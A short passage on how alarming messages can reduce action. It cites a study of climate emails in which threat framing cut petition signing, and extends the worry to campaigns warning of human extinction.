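Another risk is that alarming messages discourage people from acting. The political scientists Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline tested emails about climate change on more than 100,000 people. According to 50CAN, adding a paragraph about the threat to recipients' food or health made recipients more favourable to environmental action but reduced the number who signed a petition, by 15 per cent for food and 13 per cent for health. Levine and Kline think that people who feel threatened become less generous with their time and money.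 If warnings of human extinction have the same effect, a campaign could persuade the public yet prompt fewer letters to legislators.
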